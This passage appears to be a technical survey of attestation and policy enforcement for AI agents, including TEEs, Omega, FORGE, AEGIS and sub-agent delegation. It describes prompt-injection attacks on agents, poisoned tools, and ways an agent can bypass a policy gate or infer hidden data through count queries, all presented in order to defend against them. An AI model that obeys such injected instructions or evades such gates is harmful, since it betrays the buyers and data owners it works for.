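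Omega runs many agents inside one virtual machine protected by a TEE. AMD's processors can divide such a machine into privilege levels, and Omega uses three. A small trusted monitor runs at the most privileged level. The middle level holds a platform layer and an orchestrator, which starts the agents and applies a policy to their calls. The agents and the language model share the lowest level, in separate compartments, and can't read the memory of the levels above. The model does its calculations on an Nvidia H100 with protected memory. Omega started an agent 181 times faster than the simpler design of giving each agent its own protected virtual machine, which took about 18 seconds to start.

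The attestation works as follows:

1. When the machine boots, the processor measures the trusted monitor. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the platform layer. Both go into a virtual TPM and must match reference values inside the monitor, or the boot stops. The platform layer then attests the GPU and opens an encrypted channel to it.
2. Each user attests the platform once. The user sends a nonce, and the hardware signs a report that contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's own report, and a hash of a new public key. The user checks all this along with the TPM's measurements, and completes a key exchange. The resulting shared key encrypts the user's later requests.
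3. The first time someone runs an application, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and policy from a registry, measures each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
4. For each request, the user sends a new nonce and a policy with the input. After the agent finishes, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these new hashes with the stored ones and the nonce in a report, which it returns with the result.

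A stored hash is useful only if the component in memory still matches it. Omega relies on the privilege levels and compartments to guarantee this, and Bodea and colleagues explicitly don't defend against a component compromised after measurement. Isolation therefore has to protect a component for the whole time between measurement and use, which is a day for a model that was loaded yesterday.

Bodea and colleagues verified the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols against an attacker who can read, alter and drop any message on the network. They proved that a user who accepts the platform's report shares a key with a genuine Omega instance in the stated configuration, and the attacker never learns it. They also proved that if a user accepts a differential report, a genuine instance computed the result for that request with the required application, model,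 data and agent policy, and the attacker learned neither the request nor the result.

The proof assumes that attestation of the processor and the GPU works correctly and that the connection to the registry is secure. It models platform attestation and agent execution separately. It covers the exchange of messages but not the software that implements it, so it doesn't rule out bugs in the orchestrator. The tested prototype lacked the separation into privilege levels and the measured boot, so the experiments couldn't test the isolation that the stored hashes depend on. Bodea and colleagues estimated that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

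They give these average times over 100 runs:

| What Omega attests | Time | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | Once for each user |
| Model | 15.6 s | On first use |
| Agent | 1.6 s | On first use |
| Input and output | About 0.2 s | Every request |

As an illustration, suppose the purchasing agent ran on Omega and each of its 30 calls were a separate request. Attesting everything for each call would take

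$$30 \times (8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 0.2) = 771 \text{ seconds},$$

or almost 13 minutes. Attesting the large parts once and only the input and output for each call would take

$$(8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6) + 30 \times 0.2 = 31.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

If the agent used three models of similar size instead of one, the second figure would rise to about 63 seconds. Later tasks with the same models would need only the 6 seconds for inputs and outputs. In practice, Omega produces one report per user request, however many tools the agent calls, so a whole purchasing task would normally add about 0.2 seconds. But that report covers only the task's input and final result, so the user has to consult Omega's log for the 30 calls.

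Omega's treatment of tools on other machines is less clear. Bodea and colleagues write that Omega must measure and authenticate external tools before they influence an agent, and they list "tool attestation" as the defence against poisoned tools. But their protocol doesn't measure tools, and the configuration in the formal proof doesn't include them. When an agent calls a tool, the orchestrator checks the call against the policy and forwards it, but the protocol never requests evidence from the tool's server. The security tests used mock tools and left out tool poisoning, on the grounds that the design already prevents it. An Omega report therefore gives a supplier evidence about the agent, its model and its policy, but not about the code behind the freight tool, unless that tool has been attested separately.

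### AgenTEE: separate evidence for each component on a device

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent program, the model and each third-party application in separate TEEs. The system is for phones and other devices that run the agent locally, where the companies that supply these components may not trust one another. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which can run several TEEs on one device as protected virtual machines.

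When a virtual machine starts, it loads a public image and sends signed evidence to the company that owns the component. The company verifies this evidence, then sends its private material, such as model weights or agent prompts, over an encrypted connection. The virtual machines then attest each other before they exchange data through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read.

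This suits an agent that picks its components while running, because each newly added application has its own measurement instead of being added unmeasured to a machine that has already passed attestation. But attestation still happens at launch and at first contact, and Abdollahi and colleagues describe no fresh evidence for individual calls. The private material is loaded after the launch measurement, so the agent can use that measurement to confirm that the model's virtual machine started from the right image, but not which weights its owner then loaded. If an application contacts an airline's server from inside its virtual machine, that server has not been attested.

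No Arm hardware with this feature was on sale, so the researchers tested a prototype on a small development board with two agents and two language models. The protected version took at most 5.14% longer to answer a query than ordinary processes did. On that slow board, one chatbot took 98.3 seconds with protection and 93.5 without. The tests measured conversations between an agent and a model, but not the time for attestation or the overhead of a third virtual machine for an application.

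### When a component produces no evidence

Many of the purchasing agent's 40 tools will be hosted services that can't attest themselves. The operator can first look for an equivalent that can, such as a model from Tinfoil or another host that uses TEEs, or run a copy of the tool in the agent's own machine. If neither is possible, the gate has to refuse the service, limit what it sends to the service, or accept the service based on its identity.

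Refusal is right when the request contains something that would seriously harm the buyer if it leaked, or when nobody could notice a false answer in time. Both conditions apply to a service that reads whole contracts and summarises the buyer's obligations.

Restricting the data works if the task doesn't need the sensitive part. For example, before the gate sends a contract clause to a translation service, it can replace company names and prices with placeholders and put them back afterwards. This protects only what the gate removes, and a distinctive clause may identify the contract anyway. Restricting the data also doesn't make the service's answer correct. For a fact that several companies supply, such as an exchange rate, the gate can query two unrelated services and stop if their answers differ.

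Checking only a server's identity establishes who operates it but not what it runs. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* began with this case because its developers wanted their agent to use Google's hosted servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Before any call, the agent's host program uses a key it already trusts to verify a signed statement of the server's identity and clearance. It then applies its list of permitted tools and logs the decision.

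A provider can add a signed statement about its software. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), each server publishes a signed record for every tool, with hashes of the tool's definition and dependencies, a version number and a timestamp. Before each call, the client verifies the signature, compares both hashes with approved values, and checks that the version number hasn't decreased. A public log of these records makes it harder for a provider to show different records to different customers. The scheme catches careless changes and some attacks on the tool's dependencies. But the records are backed only by the provider's ordinary signing key, so a provider that runs different code from the code it describes will still pass the checks.

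The gate should record which kind of assurance it had for each call (hardware evidence, the provider's signed statement or identity only), so that the supplier can apply its own rules. It should also record which services normally produce evidence. Under the draft by Sardar and colleagues, a server that doesn't support attestation ignores the request for it, and a compromised server could do the same. If the freight tool attested itself yesterday and sends no evidence today, the gate should treat the call as failed rather than fall back on the tool's identity.

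## Attesting the policy that limits the agent's choices

The supplier can't check a hosted tool that produces no evidence, and the buyer can't make 40 publishers provide evidence. But the buyer controls its own gate, which applies a set of rules, called the selection policy, to every call. The buyer's machine can measure the gate and the policy and let the tools and models vary. The supplier's verifier then needs one reference value for the gate and one for the policy, whichever tools the agent picks.

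### The argument and its premises

The method depends on three premises:

- The evidence identifies the gate and the policy that applied during the run.
- Every call from the agent to the outside passed through that gate.
- The gate implements the policy correctly.

If all of them are true, every call that went ahead satisfied the policy. This holds for any model and any text in its context. An attacker who takes over the agent completely can make it propose any call, but the gate carries out only the calls that the policy permits.

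Measuring the model's weights doesn't show which tools an agent will call. The weights determine how the model responds to a given context, but the context includes documents and tool answers that nobody could have measured in advance, and most agents also add some randomness when they pick the next word. Bodea and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts. When they added a malicious instruction to its context, the figure fell to 71.2%, even though the weights, and therefore their hash, were the same.

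The conclusion is only that the policy permitted the agent's calls, not that the calls were wise or the tools' results trustworthy. If the policy permits orders of up to 5,000 euros from approved suppliers, the agent can order 400 chairs when the office needs 40, as long as the total is within the limit. It can also ask a permitted freight tool for a quote and get an inflated one.

### Semantic and property-based attestation

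Researchers wanted to attest behaviour instead of hashes long before AI agents existed. In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed doing this with a language-based virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and can inspect and restrict them, as Java's does. The verifier trusts the virtual machine, which attests to properties of the programs it runs. Their prototype had two applications, a peer-to-peer network protocol and a distributed computing system.

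In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* proposed that a machine prove it has a required property without revealing its exact configuration. According to Bechtold's *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005), the two proposals differ in that Sadeghi and Stüble's translates the required property into concrete configurations, and configurations back into properties. Typically a trusted third party does this translation by certifying that a configuration with a certain hash has the property. The verifier no longer has to track every acceptable configuration, and the machine's owner doesn't have to disclose which one the machine runs.

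The main objection is that somebody has to certify the property. If the certifier overlooks a flaw, the certificate is still valid and the verifier accepts a machine that lacks the property. The certifier also has to examine every new version, so the work of maintaining an allowlist moves to the certifier.

Attesting a gate is closer to attesting the virtual machine of Haldar and colleagues. The gate enforces the policy on every call the agent makes, so nobody has to inspect the tools to establish that every call satisfied it. Somebody still has to review the gate's code and read the policy, but that is one program and one text instead of 120 tool versions, and neither has to change when a publisher updates a tool.

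### Setting it up

1. Write the policy in a formal language, and have the gate refuse any call that no rule permits.
2. Put the gate where the agent can't reach it. The agent gets no network access of its own and no passwords or keys for outside services. The gate holds them.
3. Measure the gate and the policy before the agent starts. A measured launcher records both hashes in a register, as it would for a manifest.
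4. Control who may change the policy, and extend the register with the new hash before a change takes effect.
5. Report the policy version with each result. For each call, the gate signs the request's hash, its own decision, and the policy's hash and version number.

A company's existing purchasing rules are probably written in ordinary language. A language model can translate them into formal rules, but it may leave out a condition or invent one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) recommends checking that every relevant requirement has at least one rule, and that every rule is justified by the requirements it came from.

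The measurement has to cover everything that affects the gate's decision. If a rule refers to a list of approved suppliers that anyone in the purchasing department can edit, an edit can change the policy's effect without changing its hash. The list should therefore be part of the measured text, or the policy should contain the public key of whoever may sign the list. The program that translates the rules for the gate also needs measuring.

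Extending the register before each policy change exposes a buyer who runs the agent under a loose policy and restores the strict one just before the supplier asks for evidence. Software can't remove an entry from the register, so the verifier sees both policies.

Approval of changes can work as it does in PALAEMON, where a board has to agree. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, divide the authority differently. The owner of a data source writes a policy that sets the maximum, and the agent's developer can write a second policy that only narrows it. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of exchanges that a policy permits, $S$ the owner's policy and $A$ the agent's, then

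$$\mathcal{T}(S, A) \subseteq \mathcal{T}(S)$$

For example, the buyer's finance department could set a limit of 5,000 euros per order. The team that runs the agent could lower this to 2,000 but couldn't raise it. This would also save the supplier work. If the supplier trusts the gate to enforce the maximum, its verifier needs to recognise only the finance department's policy and can ignore later changes to the team's.

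The gate's signature gives the supplier some protection. If the supplier's server accepts only orders signed with a key that exists only in the gate's TEE, it will reject any order that bypassed the gate. This doesn't stop the agent from bypassing the gate in calls to anyone else, such as a message that sends a contract to a competitor.

### A rule for the purchasing agent in Omega's language

Omega, the cloud platform that attests large components once and reuses the result, has a policy language for calls to tools and to other agents. A rule consists of conditions joined by "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Omega translates the rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that evaluates policies, and runs it outside the agents' memory. A rule for placing orders could look like this:

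```
approved_suppliers := ["orders.supplier.example"]

allow_order :- endpointIs(s) ∧ isInList(s, approved_suppliers)
             ∧ functionIs("place_order")
             ∧ le(numCalls("place_order"), 1)
             ∧ (le(argVal("total"), 5000) ∨ userAllows("place_order"))
```

The call must go to a server on the list and use the ordering function, and the agent may order only once. A person must approve any order totaling more than 5,000.

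| Proposed call | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Order for 4,200 from the approved supplier | Goes ahead |
| Order for 9,000 from the approved supplier | Waits for a person's permission |
| Another order for 4,200 in the same task | Refused |
| Order for 300 from a server named in a hostile document | Refused |
| Order for 4,200 of something the buyer doesn't need | Goes ahead |

Small details can make the rule fail even when the policy's hash matches its reference value, so the supplier has to test the rule as well as check the hash. The call count must include the call under review, because if the gate updates it only after the call, the rule permits two orders. The model writes the `total` argument, so if the supplier's server ignores that figure and charges for the items listed, the agent could write 4,200 on an order worth 9,000. And if somebody misspells the function's name inside `numCalls`,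 the rule may count calls to a function that doesn't exist and never reach its limit.

Bodea and colleagues tested such policies against five kinds of attack that each put a malicious instruction into the agent's context. One instruction told the agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. Depending on the kind, between 90% and 100% of the attacks succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one, although for money transfers this depended on a person noticing that the amount was wrong. Checking a call took about 40 milliseconds, which would add about 1.2 seconds to the purchasing agent's 30 calls.

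The researchers wrote each policy with a particular attack in mind, so their results show that the gate enforced the rules but don't show that an operator would have thought of those rules beforehand. Blocking the harmful calls didn't fully restore the agent's normal work. GPT OSS 120B made correct calls for 81% of prompts under attack with the policy in force, compared with 71.2% without it and the normal 99%. A small DeepSeek model reached only 27.3%.

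### Rules that bring the allowlist back

A policy can list the hash of every permitted tool version, but it is then an allowlist that the gate applies, and every new tool release also changes the policy's hash.

Other kinds of rule last longer:

| What the rule checks | Example | When the policy has to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact component | Only the freight tool with this hash | At every release |
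| Publisher | Any tool signed by the freight company | When the buyer adds a publisher or a key changes |
| Capability | Any server that offers freight quotes | When the agent gets a new kind of job |
| Arguments | Only postcodes and a weight may go to a freight tool | When the job needs other data |
| Amount | Orders up to 5,000 | When the spending limit changes |

The rules in the paper on Omega mostly name a server or a function, such as `functionIs("market_data")`. Names stay the same across updates, so the policy doesn't need to change at each release, but any code with an allowed name passes the check. Omega's language has no condition for a tool's publisher. An operator would have to add one that checks the publisher's signature, and would then depend on the publisher's honesty.

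Omega's `hasCapability` condition relies on the capabilities that a server advertises. A hostile server can advertise anything, and even an honest server's description may not match its code.

Rules about arguments and amounts don't have this weakness, because the gate can read the values in the message before it leaves. They would let the purchasing agent use the freight-rebooking tool that appeared at 9:20, for which nobody has a reference value. The gate would confine the tool as it would an unknown version, though in both cases the tool could still return a false or hostile answer.

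A policy might combine these rules by listing exact hashes for the few tools that read contracts or commit money, and setting rules about arguments for the rest. The policy would then change only when one of those few tools changes.

### Proof-of-Guardrail: linking an answer to the gate that checked it

Omega's report includes the policy's hash. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler system for people who deal with a stranger's agent online. The agent's developer advertises a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's answers or tool calls against safety rules. Users can't see whether the guardrail is running, and the developer doesn't want to reveal the agent's prompts. The buyer and the supplier are in much the same position as the user and the developer.

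The system works like this:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a TEE, which measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. For each user input $x$, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response $r$.
4. The TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with $\text{Hash}(x, r)$.
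5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public source code, then checks the signature and both hashes.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1 and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The check detected all 10 simulated changes to a line of the guardrail's code, all 100 to a byte of the evidence, and all 100 to the response. These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but they didn't include attempts to get around the guardrail.

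Running inside the TEE made everything slower by 25% to 38%:

| Step | In the TEE | Outside it | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Response in the safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check by Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Response in the factual test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

Generating the evidence took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The server's cost rose more sharply, from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents, because the enclave has to hold the whole guardrail and its operating system in memory.

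The guardrails were not very accurate. Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe, which gives a combined F1 score of 0.56 out of 1. Its F1 score on safe content was 0.88. Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web, scored 0.76 on false statements and 0.67 on true ones. A user can therefore have valid proof that Llama Guard checked an answer, even though the answer is unsafe. A spending limit doesn't have this problem, because the gate can compare two numbers without error.

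Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can test the agent against it repeatedly until harmful answers get through. An agent that can run commands in the TEE could also attack the wrapper from inside, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts, which aren't executable.

The tests also show that part of a gate can easily fall outside the measurement. Llama Guard ran on another company's servers, so the evidence identified the code that called it but not the model itself. If a policy on the purchasing agent's calls depends on a remote model in this way, the supplier should treat that model as another unattested component.

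### Getting every call through the gate

Complete mediation means that every action must pass a check before it takes effect. An agent can bypass the check if, for example, it has its own network connection or a shell that can open one. Millstone and colleagues point out that hiding a tool from the agent's list doesn't help if the agent can still call it.

If the purchasing agent uses a remote model, the gate also has to check each request to that model, because the request may contain the text of a contract. Omega's policies don't cover calls to the model, on the grounds that a bad plan does nothing until the agent acts on it. That is reasonable on Omega because the model runs inside the same protected system.

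FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, enforces policies in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. It guarantees that no forbidden action goes ahead, assuming complete mediation and faithful observation. Faithful observation means that the facts the policy uses are true and that none are missing. If a secret file is recorded as public, for example, a gate can apply a rule correctly and still produce the wrong decision.

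FORGE adds checks to the functions through which an agent calls tools and sends web requests. It records each message, call and result in a graph, with links to whatever may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE looks up the action's history in the graph and checks it against the policy. For example, it can block an email to an outsider if the email depends on both a secret file and an untrusted document, but allow it if the email depends on only one of them.

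This could connect the policy with per-call attestation. The following rules would refuse an order that relies on a freight quote from an unattested machine:

```
Uses(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, e).
Uses(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, m), Uses(m, e).
Deny(a)    :- PlacesOrder(a), Uses(a, e), FreightQuote(e), not Attested(e).
```

The rules don't specify tool versions, but the verifier still needs reference values to decide what counts as attested. The rules could also be stricter than the buyer expects, because FORGE assumes that each message from the model depends on everything in its context. One unattested quote would therefore block the order, even if the agent had rejected it.

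The assumption of complete mediation fails if agent code writes directly to a network socket or to its own input and output channels, because FORGE doesn't cover those writes. Part of FORGE also runs inside the agent's program, and Palumbo and colleagues exclude policies that would let an agent tamper with that part. To convince a supplier, the buyer would have to measure the agent's program along with the policy engine, and deny the program access to shells and code interpreters.

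With those conditions met, the policies worked well in tests:

- When the researchers planted an instruction to email top-secret merger plans to an outsider, an agent with only a written warning obeyed in all 5 trials. With FORGE, it never succeeded.
- Agents that research drug side effects made 40 unauthorised requests to a US government database in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.
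- On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate of attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. When the researchers stopped counting attacks whose calls FORGE had blocked, 0.2% remained. These concerned the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check.

The median time to decide on a call was under a millisecond in the customer-service tests, but refusals can add more time because the agent has to try something else. In the email tests, tasks took 35% to 104% longer, depending on the policy. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks with FORGE and 83.7% without it. A stricter policy, which blocks every consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text, reduced the completion rate to 33.2%. In the customer-service tests, by contrast, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks.

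### Whether the gate implements the policy correctly

Millstone and colleagues call their approach out-of-band policy enforcement because the gate decides outside the model's reasoning. The gate checks both requests and answers. It can narrow a search before sending it to a database, then remove records or hide fields before the result reaches the model.

They prove that the agent's policy can't widen the owner's, and that the order of the rules doesn't matter, provided that five conditions hold:

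- The platform tells the gate which agent is calling, and every request and answer passes through the gate.
- The gate refuses any call that the owner's policy doesn't permit, and its rules and settings stay fixed during a decision.
- When the gate adds a filter to a search, both the filter and the agent's own conditions apply. If it can't ensure this, it refuses the search.
- The gate removes a field from an update only if leaving it out keeps the stored value unchanged.
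- A call that needs approval goes nowhere until an authorised person decides, and the approval covers only that exact call.

The gate also needs a description of how each tool's answer is structured, so that it can find and hide a bank account number. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular servers, of which only 234 came with such a description. Somebody would probably have to write and maintain one for most of the purchasing agent's 40 tools.

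They tested the gate in 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. The main comparison was between agents that had six written data-handling rules in their prompt and agents that had the same rules plus the gate:

| Outcome | Written rules only | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0% |
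| Agent made a forbidden change | 5.5% | 0% |
| Agent completed the task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent completed the task safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

When the researchers weighted scenarios equally, regardless of how many tasks each had, the gate reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 27.7 to 54.9). Part of the fall in completed tasks was intentional, since the suite included ten tasks that the gate should refuse and two that it should hold for approval. But in the 54 tasks where the gate was supposed to alter the request or the answer, agents finished only 71.7% of the time. The suite concentrated on cases where a policy should intervene, so these figures don't predict how often a gate would interfere with ordinary work.

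The remaining leaks didn't break any rule. In four trials, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another, it searched on a hidden field and learned the field's contents from the number of matches. The purchasing agent could use the same kind of search to learn a competitor's confidential price. If it can ask how many quotes are below a certain figure, ten searches can find one price among 1,000 possible values.

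The tests also showed, by accident, that correct enforcement can depend on software the evidence doesn't cover. In 116 of the main trials, a bug in the simulated database mishandled searches that the gate had narrowed, and in 65 of them the search came out broader than the policy allowed. The gate's own code was fine and its hash would have matched. Leaving out these trials changed the result only slightly, from 41.2 points to 40.5.

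A mathematical proof doesn't rule out such problems, because it applies to a model of the gate and not to the code. The researchers therefore also ran the code through a grid of 352 test cases and introduced faults to see whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected all 23 faults that changed the gate's behaviour. A supplier could reasonably ask for similar results before adding the gate's hash to its allowlist.

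### AEGIS: attesting what the agent did

An operator can attest the agent's actions instead of the rules and the program that enforces them, and let the verifier compare those actions with the rules. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this on shared scientific computing clusters in *Attestation is All You Need*. They are concerned about an agent that has a researcher's full permissions and obeys an instruction hidden in a data file.

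The AEGIS system gives each agent a signed profile of what its task requires, including the files, network addresses and tools it may use and the amount of data it may send. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens files, starts programs and makes connections. Every second, the machine signs a summary of this activity and sends it to a central verifier. If the agent has broken a constraint, the verifier can have it slowed down, cut off from shared files, suspended or stopped.

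In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected all four attacks, each tried three times, after about half a second. By then, the agent had sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is enough for a password. A gate would have stopped the call before it ran, so AEGIS is better suited to limiting large data thefts than to preventing a single bad order.

In a separate simulation, AEGIS detected three of four attacks using its constraints without the optional list of known malicious instructions. Four attacks are too few to estimate its detection rate in general. With constraints only on file paths, it detected none. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action.

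The monitor would detect a connection from the purchasing agent to an unlisted server. It couldn't tell an order for 900 from one for 9,000, because it measures how much data leaves but can't read encrypted messages. The supplier would also have to trust the kernel, the monitor and the cluster's scheduler, which Li and colleagues assume are sound. If the buyer measures the kernel and the monitor at boot, the supplier can at least check that they are the expected ones.

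## Extending the checks to sub-agents started during the run

A gate can check every call the purchasing agent makes, but one of those calls may start another agent, which makes its own calls. Unlike a freight-quote tool, which runs code somebody wrote beforehand, a sub-agent that compares freight quotes decides which tools to call, which model to consult and whether to hand part of the job to a further agent. If the supplier relies on the sub-agent's answer, it also relies on these choices, including those the sub-agent made after it was checked.

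The parent also writes the sub-agent's instructions during the run. A hostile sentence in a document the parent has read can therefore reach the sub-agent as an instruction from its parent.

### What to do when a sub-agent starts

The parent's gate should handle the start, since the parent's model might skip a step:

1. **Identify it.** The gate measures the sub-agent's code, model and selection policy and looks them up in the allowlist. It also records a hash of the instructions, which no allowlist can contain because the parent has only just written them.
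2. **Pass on less.** The gate issues permissions for this task only. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends limiting them to what the sub-task needs. The freight sub-agent needs a few freight tools, two postcodes and a weight, but not the contracts or the key for placing orders.
3. **Require the same below.** The sub-agent's own calls go through a gate that applies these steps to anything the sub-agent starts.
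4. **Get evidence back with the result.** The sub-agent's host signs a hash of the answer and sends it with the measurements, the permissions and the evidence for any further agents. The parent's gate checks all this before the answer reaches the parent's model.

A sub-agent is often a second conversation inside the parent's program. The parent's measurement then already covers its code, and only the model, tools and instructions are new. But nothing separates the two agents in memory, so a sub-agent that can run code could alter its parent.

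The signature in step 4 matters most when another company runs the sub-agent. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, have the company's server software rather than the agent sign each output, because an agent that held the key could sign anything. They also examine who should sign the record that one agent gave work to another. Suppose a thief steals the key of a company that reads contracts for the buyer. If only the sub-agent's side signs the record, the thief can invent a task from the buyer and the verifier will accept it. If the parent's side must sign too, the verifier will reject the invented task unless the thief also has the parent's key.

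In a test with a live model, all 30 tasks passed verification, and the evidence increased the average time from 771 to 813 milliseconds. The signatures show who released an answer and who asked for it, but a harmful answer also gets a valid signature.

### Permissions that can only shrink

In Zhou's certificate system, a parent agent issues its sub-agent's certificate, which contains four limits. For a parent $p$ and a child $c$, the verifier requires

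$$\text{tier}_c \le \text{tier}_p, \quad \text{depth}_c < \text{depth}_p, \quad \text{models}_c \subseteq \text{models}_p, \quad \text{rate}_c \le \text{rate}_p$$

The tier limits how sensitive a credential the agent may use, and the rate caps how often it may act. Each sub-agent must have a lower depth than the agent that started it, so an agent with depth $d$ can have at most $d$ generations below it. If the purchasing agent has depth 1, its two sub-agents have depth 0 and can't start sub-agents of their own.

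Zhou tested two attacks on these rules. In "phantom delegation", a compromised agent issues its sub-agent a certificate for more sensitive credentials than its own. The verifier rejects this certificate after comparing it with the parent's, which the parent can't edit because somebody above it signed it. In "depth overflow", an agent at depth 0 tries to start another, and the verifier rejects the new agent's certificate. In a test pipeline with a coordinator and four specialist agents, the checks caught both attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs with 630 tool calls. These tests confirm that the checks work as designed against attacks Zhou constructed.

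None of the four limits compares a sub-agent's tools with its parent's, so a parent without an ordering tool could issue a certificate for a sub-agent that has one. *DelegateGuard* (2026) closes this gap by also requiring the sub-agent's operations, data labels and destinations to be subsets of the parent's. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may start a formatter that can transform text and send it to the user. If the formatter's permissions also name an outside web address, the system refuses to issue them. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a sub-agent that needs more permissions than its parent has should get them from someone else with the authority to grant them.

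Limiting each sub-agent separately also doesn't limit what they can spend in total. If the purchasing agent may spend 5,000 euros and gives two sub-agents a limit of 5,000 each, they can spend 10,000 together without either exceeding its limit. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the combined budgets of all sub-agents running at once not exceed what the parent has left. The program that tracks the budget has to reserve each amount in a single step, or two sub-agents could claim the same money.

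A depth limit caps the length of a chain of sub-agents but not the total number of agents. If the limit is 3 and each agent can start ten sub-agents, one agent could have $10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}110$ descendants. An operator needs a separate limit on the total, and the agents shouldn't keep the count themselves. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure sets such limits at the start of the session and tracks them, and no agent can negotiate a higher one.

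Existing web standards don't enforce any of this. OAuth's token exchange records who delegated to whom but treats the record as informational, according to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). Another draft submitted to the IETF defines a token whose permissions a parent can narrow without contacting the original issuer. A server that has the issuer's public key can then check the whole chain offline. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a system that takes about 0.22 milliseconds to check each link.

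However, like a stored attestation result, a token that a server checks offline can still be accepted after a revocation. *AGENTCAP* (2026) instead checks every link for revocation each time, from the last agent back to the root, without relying on earlier results. The buyer could reserve this full check for permissions to commit money.

Reducing a sub-agent's permissions doesn't control what information its parent passes to it. The purchasing agent could copy a clause from the contract sub-agent's answer into its instructions to the freight sub-agent, which can contact outside companies. The gate should check those instructions as it would any other outgoing message.

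### Who checks the sub-agent

When the order arrives, the supplier has to decide about three agents, of which it deals with only one. Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters*, sort out the same problem for devices made of several parts, such as a router with plug-in cards. Their draft expired in August 2026, but the arrangements it describes carry over to agents:

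| Arrangement | What the supplier learns | What the supplier must trust, besides the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parent checks and vouches | The purchasing agent's measurements, and a statement that both sub-agents passed | The buyer's verifier and the buyer's allowlist |
| The supplier checks every agent | The code, model and policy of all three agents | Its own allowlist, and that the evidence leaves no agent out |
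| A common platform starts and measures them all | The platform's measurements, and a log of the agents it started | The platform's code, and its isolation of the agents from one another |

If the parent vouches for its sub-agents, the buyer's gate acts as their verifier and includes the results in its own evidence. The supplier needs few reference values and learns little about the buyer's business, but it can't apply a stricter standard than the buyer's. If the supplier has revoked a model that the buyer still accepts, the supplier won't notice that the contract sub-agent used it. The gate must also do more than examine the signature on a sub-agent's evidence, which Richardson and colleagues point out doesn't count as appraising it.

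The supplier can apply its own rules if it receives evidence from every agent, but it must also know how many agents there were. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a car whose wheels each attest themselves, where evidence of three good wheels doesn't make the car trustworthy. The buyer could send flawless evidence for the purchasing agent and one sub-agent but leave out the other sub-agent. Only a measured gate that records every start can rule this out, so the supplier still depends on the parent for the list of agents.

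The sub-agents, like the machine behind the freight quote, may also no longer exist when the order arrives, in which case they can't answer a fresh nonce from the supplier. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the verifiers either all share one nonce or each use their own. A shared nonce works if the supplier sends it before the task begins. Otherwise the buyer's gate has to issue the nonces, and the supplier has to trust the gate about when the sub-agents ran.

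If the sub-agents belong to different companies, the supplier may also want proof of who took part. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), the user signs a list of permitted agents at the start, and each agent may pass work only to agents on the list. Every message is signed and contains a hash of the previous one, so a verifier can check the complete path. This identifies the agents but not the software they ran.

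A shared platform can start and measure the agents itself, as Omega does. Ordinary operating systems don't, because they handle a parent giving a sub-agent too much power as one process sending a message to another, as *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper proposes a layer between agents and the operating system that every delegation must go through. In *InterSAGE*, such a layer holds the agents' private keys and carries out mutual attestation for them, using only local operations if both agents are on one machine.

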